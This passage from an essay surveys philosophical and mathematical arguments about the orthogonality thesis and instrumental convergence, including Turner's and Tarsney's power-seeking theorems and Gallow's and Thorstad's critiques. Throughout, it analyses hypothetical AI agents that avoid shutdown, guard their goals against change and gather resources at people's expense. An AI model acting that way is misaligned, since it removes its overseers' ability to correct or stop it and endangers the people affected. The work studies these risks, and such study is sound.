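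Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, gives an earlier version in which aliens offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to earn it. They would remember to grow food, and would do scientific research if it led to better factories. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is that an agent that simply wants paperclips can be just as capable as one that makes them for the money, and need not be any more complicated. The strong form would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only because a mental defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are.

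The argument seems to cover inexpressible goals. Nobody can hire people to do a job that no person can understand, but a more capable mind might understand the job and do it for pay. By the same reasoning, another mind could do it without pay. The argument doesn't cover goals that nobody could achieve however much they were paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

A weak point is the assumption that skill at planning doesn't depend on motives. Human engineers become good at their work partly because they are curious. Yudkowsky replies that a paperclip maximizer would study electromagnetism without any curiosity, because it would see that the knowledge could help it make more paperclips. If a critic can see that curiosity is useful, so can a machine that plans better than the critic. This reply is convincing for a machine that is already very capable, but it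 doesn't show that a machine could become so capable without curiosity, because a beginner can't yet tell which knowledge will be useful.

Armstrong offers a different reason to think that planning ability and goals can vary independently. He imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that does nothing but accurately answer questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. That AI could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal, so the two together would act as a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who thinks that no superintelligence could have a particular goal must therefore think that nobody could build an oracle.

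### How the birds see it

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine birds that care whether a nest holds a prime number of stones. One bird worries that this goal must be arbitrary if aliens might not share it. A second bird disagrees, arguing that they can't decide to stop caring about their nests, just as a bird that loves vanilla seed can't decide to prefer chocolate. An alien that ignores the number of stones isn't wrong about whether thirteen is correct, because it never asks the question.

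The second bird compares this to a sense of humour. An alien could learn which jokes birds find funny, but it would not enjoy them. The first bird then asks why rich, advanced aliens wouldn't give themselves a sense of humour and correct nests, since both would be so easy for them. The answer is that aliens might well want new goals, but they would choose them by what they already cared about, and nothing they cared about would give them a reason to want prime numbers of stones.

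The quarry machine could likewise learn to predict which songs will be popular without enjoying any of them. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, another page of the supplement, argues that people find some kinds of work dull because of their biology and ancestry, and that a machine need not share the feeling. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a cube-making AI could "ace a written exam on ethics", but that its actions would still depend only on what produces the most cubes.

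### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for one kind of intelligence but argue that this is the wrong kind for the standard argument about human extinction. They reconstruct that argument roughly as follows:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
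2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction.

The first premise concerns general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level, including the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. The same mistake occurs in the argument that feathers are light, what is light can't be dark, and so feathers can't be dark.

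Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" a single meaning. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. Even people raised to count grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up, so a superior mind should be able to too.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. The Go program AlphaGo plays better than any person but threatens nobody, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to look beyond the game and take into account, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames, where a frame determines what counts as relevant to a problem. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle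 to win the war.

Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. In the usual stories, it can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but it apparently can't think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why a machine that can think about so much outside the game would not also question its goal.

### Whether reflection would change the goal

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent AI need not abandon a goal that seems senseless. It could reflect on its final goal, and sometimes it probably would, but it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximizer that considered protecting ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would usually keep its own. Yudkowsky compares this to offering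 Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want anyone to die.

An agent may still change its goal when doing so serves that goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip maximizer. The captor promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip the captor comes across if the maximizer refuses. The maximizer agrees because this will result in more paperclips. In Bostrom's less dramatic examples, an agent might come to value keeping promises for its own sake, so that others will trade with it, or might drop part of a complicated goal if storing that part uses more resources than it is worth. Since the agent makes these changes to serve its old goal, there is no reason to expect the new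 one to look more sensible to people.

Häggström also explains why the Go machine might never reach moral conclusions. A mind may be able to consider a claim without being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence, for example, makes a mind less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. The Go machine can consider the claim that killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means winning fewer games, the machine may correctly decide that the claim is false. If "bad" means breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree with the claim and still not care.

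In defending their position to readers, Müller and Cannon suggest that a purely instrumental intelligence would be very limited, and that an AI general enough to threaten humanity would be too general for the orthogonality thesis to apply. They take the thesis to imply that such an AI can't consider whether a world with less pain would be better. This seems mistaken, because the thesis is about what an agent wants and places no limit on what it can think about. They also accept that they have no theory of how an agent could judge all its goals without holding at least one of them fixed. Without such a theory, it is hard to see why reflection would lead a machine to give up making paperclips.

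The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people do seem to change their final goals. A banker who has lived for money may become a monk. Häggström suggests that people's goals shift because they don't know clearly what they want, or perhaps have no final goals at all. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. But hunger strikers sometimes starve to death for a cause. Häggström also concedes that his own reasoning is slightly circular. He argues that if an AI gave up paperclips for something worthier, paperclips were never its real final goal, but this argument assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal.

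The five-step argument seems to require only instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design or use it badly. The quarry machine has to consider water rights, banks and roads as well as gravel, but it can do so because each of them affects the patterns. If thinking this broadly led the machine to question the patterns and adopt another goal, the town would still live next to a far more capable agent. The town would be better off only if the new goal happened to leave it more water. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against predictions of extinction than against the claim that such a machine matters.

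### Knowing what is good

If there are objective moral truths, as moral realists believe, a superintelligence might discover that human happiness is worth more than rows of glass rods, much as it might discover a new theorem. Häggström points out that this would protect people only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn the moral truths and anyone who knew them would act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

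Parts of it are popular among philosophers. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent favoured moral internalism, which in its strong form holds that people who sincerely judge an act to be right must be motivated to do it. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer probably hold both views.

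Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence behave well. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never feel any inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgments, since the right motivation is missing. Similarly, if a machine declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that the declaration wasn't sincere.

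Bostrom separates intelligence from rationality with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An imaginary man cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute it, but the man could still be brilliant at persuading a busy surgeon to schedule his operation for a Tuesday. Some philosophers define intelligence so that it includes having reasonable goals. Yudkowsky replies that an agent able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy, is no less powerful if we refuse to call it intelligent.

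A moral realist can still insist that fully grasping moral truth would motivate any mind, however alien. Häggström doubts this but can't rule it out, and he accepts that if the realist is right, most of his reasoning about the paperclip maximizer fails. Even then, the outcome might be bad for people. If the moral truth were that only pleasure matters, a machine that acted on it might replace humans with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

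### Possible and likely

Critics complain that advocates of the orthogonality thesis, when challenged, defend only the claim that a superintelligence could have inhuman goals, but later talk as though it probably would. The name may encourage this, because "orthogonal" suggests to many readers that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. Step 2 requires only that such goals be possible, but anyone deciding how much to worry also needs to know how likely they are.

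Yudkowsky argues that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that no mind has some property has that many chances to be false. This is a good reason to think that minds with very strange goals are possible. It's easy to confuse this with the claim that such minds are likely, which the argument doesn't support because AI companies don't pick minds at random. Most ways of combining the ingredients in a restaurant kitchen would taste terrible, but diners usually get an edible meal because the cook has chosen the combination.

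Most writers on the thesis draw this distinction somewhere. Armstrong thinks the thesis is mainly useful to AI designers as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. But Bostrom also writes that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with humanlike values. Yudkowsky and Soares think training favours goals that are complex, weird and unintended, though they say this has nothing to do with orthogonality. Both claims are about how people build AI, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't support either of them.

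Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that large language models absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from human writing, and that these values help them focus on what is relevant. He adds that an intelligence without such values would face too many possible outcomes to evaluate. The first point is plausible, but it applies to only one way of building AI. The second is weaker, because a paperclip maximizer could judge relevance by whether something affects the number of paperclips. It would need shortcuts, since it couldn't calculate every consequence of its actions, but so would a charity that wants to reduce poverty.

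Human history offers weak evidence in both directions. In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. Armstrong in effect replies with his own list: Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and the microbiologist Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme, was far worse. Both writers chose their examples by hand, and all these people had human brains, so we can learn little about machines from either list.

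The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that intelligence and morality might go together in machines too, because learning to respond to the morally important features of a situation may depend on learning to respond to its other features, and vice versa. If so, an AI that became generally intelligent would tend to pick up moral abilities along the way. Dung replies that having moral abilities is not the same as being motivated to act morally. He also points to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results. Developers can use it to train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, and some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because that earns points. But he leaves open whether such a wide variety of rewards could produce a system that can handle complex real-world tasks.

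Armstrong doubts that all superintelligent AIs would end up with the same few goals. Someone building an AI to pursue a strange goal would try to keep it from changing that goal, and convergence would require every such attempt to fail. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Design mistakes don't support convergence either, because they could just as easily produce a wider range of goals.

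Häggström describes a middle position, in which an AI's goals may shift over time but settle on one of a limited number of stable goals. Designers would then have to make sure that an AI starts close to a good one. Yudkowsky reports that Christiano takes seriously a version in which only some goals survive reflection in a powerful AI, and goals friendly to humans may not be among them. Christiano doesn't think this version is the most likely, however.

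## Mathematical models of agents whose goals are unknown

Even if a capable AI could have almost any final goal and keep it, instrumental convergence would let people who don't know the goal predict some of what the AI will do. It is the main theoretical support for step 3 of the argument, that pursuing most alien goals changes things people depend on. Over the past decade, several researchers have tried to prove some version of it.

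### The informal claim

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that all advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the idea but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

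Bostrom lists five widely useful aims: survival, unchanged final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The quarry machine has a reason to pursue each of them, whatever its patterns are for. It can't lay rods after someone scraps it, and it would lay fewer if someone changed its goal to gardening. It could lay more with better judgment, better furnaces and more electricity.

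Bostrom describes two other ways to predict what an AI will do. One is to know which goal its designers succeeded in giving it, and the other is to know that its mind was copied from a human's. Neither helps with an unknown goal in a mind unlike ours, so predictions can rely only on instrumental reasons. These become a better guide as the AI becomes more capable, because it is less likely to overlook them. But they only suggest what the AI will try to secure, and its methods could still surprise everyone.

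There are exceptions. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An AI with reliable expert advisers might have no reason to become more intelligent. Software that can copy itself might accept the loss of one copy if another has the same goals, and a latecomer might find that rivals already hold all the resources worth having. These exceptions make it hard to tell how much the claim about "most goals" predicts. A small model makes the claim more precise.

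### A choice between one outcome and three

An agent comes to a fork in a path. The left branch ends in a single outcome. The right branch leads to a second fork, where the agent can pick any of three other outcomes. The agent cares only about which outcome it reaches. We don't know what it wants, so we give each outcome a random utility, a number for how much the agent wants that outcome. We choose each number independently from the same range.

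Suppose the left outcome gets 0.62 and the three on the right get 0.15, 0.71 and 0.40. The agent goes right to get the 0.71. It would go left only if the left outcome had the highest utility of all four. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4. In general:

probability of taking the larger branch = n ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of outcomes on that branch

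If there is one outcome on the left and 99 on the right, the agent goes right 99 times in 100. The outcomes on the right are no better on average, but the best of the hundred is very likely to be among them. If going left means being switched off and going right means staying on with 99 things to do, we can be 99 per cent confident that the agent will stay on if it can, without knowing anything about its goal.

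This confidence depends on the agent caring about the differences between the 99 outcomes. If they are 99 patterns of glass rods, for example, the agent might regard some of them as equally good.

| How the agent sees the 99 patterns | Probability of going right |
|---|---|
| All different | 99% |
| Nine groups of eleven equally good patterns | 90% |
| Three groups of 33 equally good patterns | 75% |
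| All equally good | 50% |

The utilities in the lower rows are correlated, so we can infer how much the agent wants some patterns from how much it wants another. The right branch therefore offers fewer real alternatives than it seems to. This is especially difficult with inexpressible goals, because people would have to count outcomes using distinctions they can't draw. The machine might treat two rows of rods as completely different when they look the same to every human, or treat 99 futures as the same when humans see differences between them.

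The prediction also fails if the goal is easy to satisfy. Suppose the agent finds nine out of ten outcomes good enough, doesn't care which of those it gets, and tosses a coin when both branches offer one. When the left outcome is good enough, which happens 90 per cent of the time, the agent goes right about half the time. Otherwise it almost always goes right. Overall, it goes right about 55 per cent of the time, whether the right branch has three outcomes or 99. If the right branch also takes slightly longer and the agent dislikes waiting, it goes left whenever the left outcome is good enough, and the probability of going right falls to about 10 per cent. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its mind would delay the delivery.

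Some goals that sound modest are not easy to satisfy in this sense. Bostrom points out that an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips might count them, check the count, and then gather resources for another check, because each check makes success slightly more certain. But it would keep checking only if it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do so.

### Rewards that change places

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved similar results for much more complicated worlds. It modeled them as Markov decision processes with a finite number of states, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and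 1, determines how much later rewards count. When γ is near 0, only the next step matters, and when it is near 1, the distant future matters almost as much as the present.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal agent would do on average over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in.
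- R(s) is the reward for being in that state now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it.
- V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect from there.
- The factor (1 − γ) ÷ γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay permanently or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

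Turner and colleagues determine what "most" goals favour by rearranging the rewards in a reward function and counting how many arrangements favour each choice. In the branch model, for example, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the four outcomes. Going right is best in the 18 arrangements that put the 10 on the right, and going left is best in the other 6. The counts are the same for any four different numbers.

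Their main theorem is about an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. In the long run, such an agent settles into a pattern, such as staying in one state or going round a cycle. Suppose that swapping the labels of some states would turn one set of these patterns into part of a larger set, and that neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns that could be optimal. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states favour ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

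A shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead stay permanently in any of several other states, at least as many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutting down, and sometimes more do. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive over running straight into a ghost, although few of them resemble the game's usual score.

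Turner and colleagues' theorem assumes a finite world and an agent that always knows which state it is in, acts optimally, and values the distant future as much as the present. An agent that cares only about its next step gains nothing from having more choices afterwards. The theorem also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although AI designers usually try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for more realistic agents, but they haven't proved this.

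Even within the model, the most powerful position is not always the best one to aim for. In one example, a longer route gives access to three final states and a more direct route to only two of them. With random rewards, the longer route leads to more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but the direct route also gives access to the best final state two times in three, and the agent then has no reason to take the longer one.

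Seeking power in this sense can also be harmless. An agent in a room with a vase will tend not to smash the vase straight away, because that would leave the agent with fewer options. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

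### Agents that are not optimal

No AI follows a perfect policy in the real world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore considers any procedure that turns an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. The paper calls a procedure retargetable if rearranging its setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

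In a simplified Pac-Man, the game ends with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. If each setting that leads to the ghost has two rearrangements that lead to fruit, and no two ghost settings share a rearrangement, there must be at least twice as many fruit settings as ghost settings. With n such rearrangements for each ghost setting, the ratio is at least n to one. The general theorem applies the same counting argument to any two sets of outcomes.

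An agent that maximises utility is retargetable, but so are much simpler procedures, such as one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only if the number is 1, or one that ignores its setting and picks one of the three endings at random. A procedure that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable. The theorem therefore covers many kinds of system. The random picker gets fruit two times in three without wanting anything, so a tendency of this kind is not by itself evidence that a system is trying to gain power.

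The theorem is more informative when a system needs skill to be retargetable. The learning program DQN never got out of the first room of another video game, Montezuma's Revenge, so rewards in other rooms could not affect what it learned. A better explorer might stay in the first room because a key there earns more than a sword elsewhere, but swapping the two rewards would send it out to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive learning methods are more retargetable. If they are right, the theorem would apply to capable AI, since a capable agent would still do well if given a different goal.

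"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" lists three situations in which its results don't apply or aren't worrying. An AI's goals might suit people, the AI might not be retargetable, or it might be retargetable only in its individual moves and not in where it ends up. To illustrate the third, suppose four of the five possible opening moves in Montezuma's Revenge kill the player. Most rewards for individual moves would favour one of those four, but most rewards for later outcomes would favour the move that keeps the player alive. The paper also cautions that a system trained on a reward doesn't necessarily come to want that reward.

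### Tarsney's random agent

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney objects that theorems like these assume too much about an agent's goals and situation. In reinforcement learning, for example, the goal is usually a sum of rewards collected over time. Tarsney's model is a decision tree with choices, chance events and at least three possible final outcomes. A strategy for the whole tree produces a lottery, which gives each outcome a probability. The agent can rank the outcomes in any way, but it always chooses a strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

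A "random agent" gets its utilities from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a set of utilities more or less likely.
- It is regular, so it doesn't rule out any range of possible utilities in advance.
- It almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random. The conditions don't require the utilities to be independent, but symmetry rules out an agent that values all the outcomes on the right branch equally and the one on the left differently.

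Tarsney treats an instrumental goal as a ranking of the positions an agent could put itself in. Convergence has three strengths, depending on how likely a random agent is to choose a higher-ranked position over a lower-ranked one. The goal is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

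On this account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider".

| Type of power | What the stronger position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the weaker one offers, with room to adjust each in every direction | Absolute |
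| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling outcomes | Strict |

In the simplest case, inclusion, one position offers every option that another does, plus an extra one. The extra option can't hurt an agent that is free to ignore it, and some agents will want it. An agent with a random goal is therefore more likely to choose the position with the extra option, but it isn't certain to, because an agent with no use for that option picks between the two positions at random.

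To illustrate interiority, suppose that an agent in the weaker position gets each of three outcomes with probability one third, whatever it does. In the stronger position, it can move one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another is better off in the stronger position, so a random agent is practically certain to choose it. Money, energy and computing power may have roughly this effect.

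Relabelling allows comparisons between positions that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the prediction. In one of Tarsney's examples, the upper branch gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The lower branch offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If A and B swap names, the lower branch contains the upper branch's lottery plus one more, so it counts as more powerful. But C has the same probability in every lottery, and both lower lotteries make B more likely than the upper branch does. The agent therefore goes down if it prefers B to A and up if it prefers A to B, and the two preferences are equally likely.

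These results support several of the aims that Bostrom expects most agents to share. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died, so survival doesn't narrow its range of lotteries. Likewise, an agent can ignore free information, a point close to a theorem by I. J. Good. The case for acquiring resources is weaker because it assumes that resources help with any goal.

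Any agent with preferences will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is more powerful in the sense of interiority. But Tarsney admits that inclusion and interiority are very demanding conditions. Nearly every real choice closes off something that another choice would have left open.

### Positions that power cannot rank

A measure that ranked every position by power, including those that involve trade-offs, would be more useful. Tarsney proves that no such ranking can be a convergent goal for every kind of random agent.

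Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent has to choose between a veto and a boost. The veto rules out one outcome of its choice and gives the other nine a probability of 1/9 each. The boost raises one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/4 and gives the other nine 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please assigns a utility of 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the other. An agent that is hard to please assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other nine. The table shows their expected utilities.

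| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The first agent takes the veto because it wants to prevent the one disaster, while the second takes the boost because it wants a better chance of the one outcome it likes. Both count as having unknown goals because we don't know which outcome either cares about. To predict which option an agent will take, we would have to know something about its goal, such as whether it is easy to satisfy.

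The problem disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, if it maximises expected utility, it can do no better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence will be a better guide to the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than to that of an AI in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and may make an agent lose other things it wants. The theory therefore doesn't help much in predicting what the quarry machine will do early on, when it is one of many customers for gravel. It would help more once the machine could overrule everyone else, but by then people could do less with the prediction.

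### Gallow's random desires

Gallow distinguishes the claim that power, resources and so on would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent would be rational to pursue them. Bostrom's definition treats these as one claim. Being a billionaire might help Gallow in many ways, for example, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and probably fail.

In the branch model, a cost attached to the right branch can make the agent much less likely to go there. Suppose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reaching the right branch lowers the agent's utility by 0.3. With three outcomes on the right, the probability of going there falls from 75 per cent to about 45, and with 99 outcomes it falls from 99 per cent to 69. A superintelligent agent might find it much easier to acquire resources, but Gallow warns against assuming that this makes the cost small, because a cost is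 whatever the agent doesn't want, and we don't know what that is.

Gallow also models an agent with random desires. Its desires for different possible futures are independent, have the same average strength, and are each as likely to be above that average as below it. In a one-off choice between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the probability of 3/4 for going right in the branch model, because the agent there has four plans, each equally likely to be best, and three of them begin by going right.

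Gallow accepts this result. In one example, an agent is offered a prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. An agent that chooses a complete plan at the start is very likely to wait on the first day, because only one plan takes the first prize. Gallow concludes that random agents are biased towards choices that lead to more choices.

Agents with random desires are also biased towards leaving less to chance, if those desires are drawn from a bell curve. An option with one certain result may be wonderful or terrible for such an agent. When an option could have any of a hundred results, the good and bad ones tend to average out, so it is rarely the best available.

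Third, these agents are biased towards keeping their desires. Suppose an agent will soon choose between A and B, and a change of desires would make it choose A. The change is unnecessary if the agent already prefers A, and leads it to choose the option it currently likes less if it prefers B. According to a summary, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third author, disagrees with Bostrom on this point and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

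Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Suppose an agent can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six risk of death. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Most plans begin with roulette, so an agent that chooses at random among plans will probably play. Similarly, wiping out humanity could leave an agent with fewer choices, because other agents often create new decisions for it to make. Gallow adds that something can remain unlikely even when an agent is biased towards it. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

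The roulette example depends on treating each plan's result as a separate random draw. An agent that cares about glass rods would probably see most futures in which it dies in the first round as equally bad, whatever it had planned to do in the second. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agrees that critics should direct their objections at how probabilities are spread over desires. But Gallow considers this the most natural way to represent the idea that an intelligent agent could want anything, and asks what critics would use instead. That is a fair challenge to anyone who says that "most" goals favour power, because they also need a way of counting goals.

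Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make the claim true but trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's goals effectively without giving anything up, then it is useful, but free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. Tarsney replies that the results about inclusion and interiority are simple to prove but still informative. They cover survival and information, and they imply that agents may take risks to gain power. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether the existing accounts can support the dangerous version of the thesis.

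### How much power an agent would want

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments are strong enough to support predictions of catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

1. Some things would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
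3. They are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with catastrophic results.

The usual argument for catastrophe requires that an AI would seek power even at great harm to others, not just that power would be useful to it. Thorstad says that money would help him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure he wouldn't be caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may want power without wanting to destroy all its rivals, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

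Informal arguments for the third claim often start from the difficulty of giving an AI the right goal. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to run more experiments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad accepts that training may go wrong to some degree, but sees no evidence that it will go wrong badly enough. The conversation is evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do, because an agent can understand ethics without acting on it.

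Thorstad also has three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. One is that it mainly supports the wrong premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people might be unable to stop an AI that wanted to disempower humanity. But it doesn't explain why an AI would want to do that, since an AI that wants to save whales also has a reason to stay switched on.

A second objection imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent can move around counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would make the danger easy to avoid. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same. But then the number of states no longer determines what the agent does, and the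 argument about shutdown relied on that number.

The defender's reply seems right, and it raises the problem of correlated utilities again. The case for avoiding shutdown can still hold, because an agent that cares about the outside world may find shutdown and Dreamland equally useless but still care a lot about which of the many futures it stays active in. But this is an assumption about what the agent cares about, and we can't establish it by counting states.

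Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, regardless of what it would do if those values were swapped between outcomes. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Thorstad would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but that doesn't make the robbery likely. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime without making a crime much more likely. Thorstad thinks an AI with a reasonable capacity for moral learning, trained on reasonable data, could similarly conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

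This is a strong objection to treating the goals of real AI systems as random. It is weaker against step 3, which is about an AI that already has an alien goal, so we can't assume training has made it care about people. Even so, "most alien goals" has no definite meaning until someone says how to count them.

Tarsney responds to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney accepts that previous work had not produced a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal, and claims only to establish "a non-trivial grain of truth". Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals or be hard to align with human values, but points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

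### From open options to a dry river

An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't give way, their power conflicts at least partly, but Tarsney leaves for future work the question of when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

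The quarry machine could keep its options open by saving money, storing spare parts, studying geology, damming the river or refusing to sign a twenty-year contract. Each might let it reach more outcomes, but only the dam would leave the town without water. The dam could also close off options if it turned suppliers and courts against the machine. Most goals favour keeping options open, but we can't infer from this which of these the machine will choose, or whether it would rather spare the town or trade with it.

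The amount of water the machine needs also matters. Suppose the river supplies 100 units a day and the town needs 60. The machine can use up to 40 units without depriving anyone. If its goal is exactly 400 kilometres of pattern, 30 units may be enough. If it wants as much pattern as possible, it could use the town's 60 units as well. It would use the water to cool its furnaces, so it could drain the river by pursuing its goal directly, without seeking power. Instrumental convergence gives agents with other goals a reason to want the same water, provided that they care about long-term outcomes, which some AI systems may not. Whether they would take more than 40 units depends on how much they could use, what else they care about and what they would lose by taking it, and the theorems don't specify any of these.

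## What human goals have meant for other species

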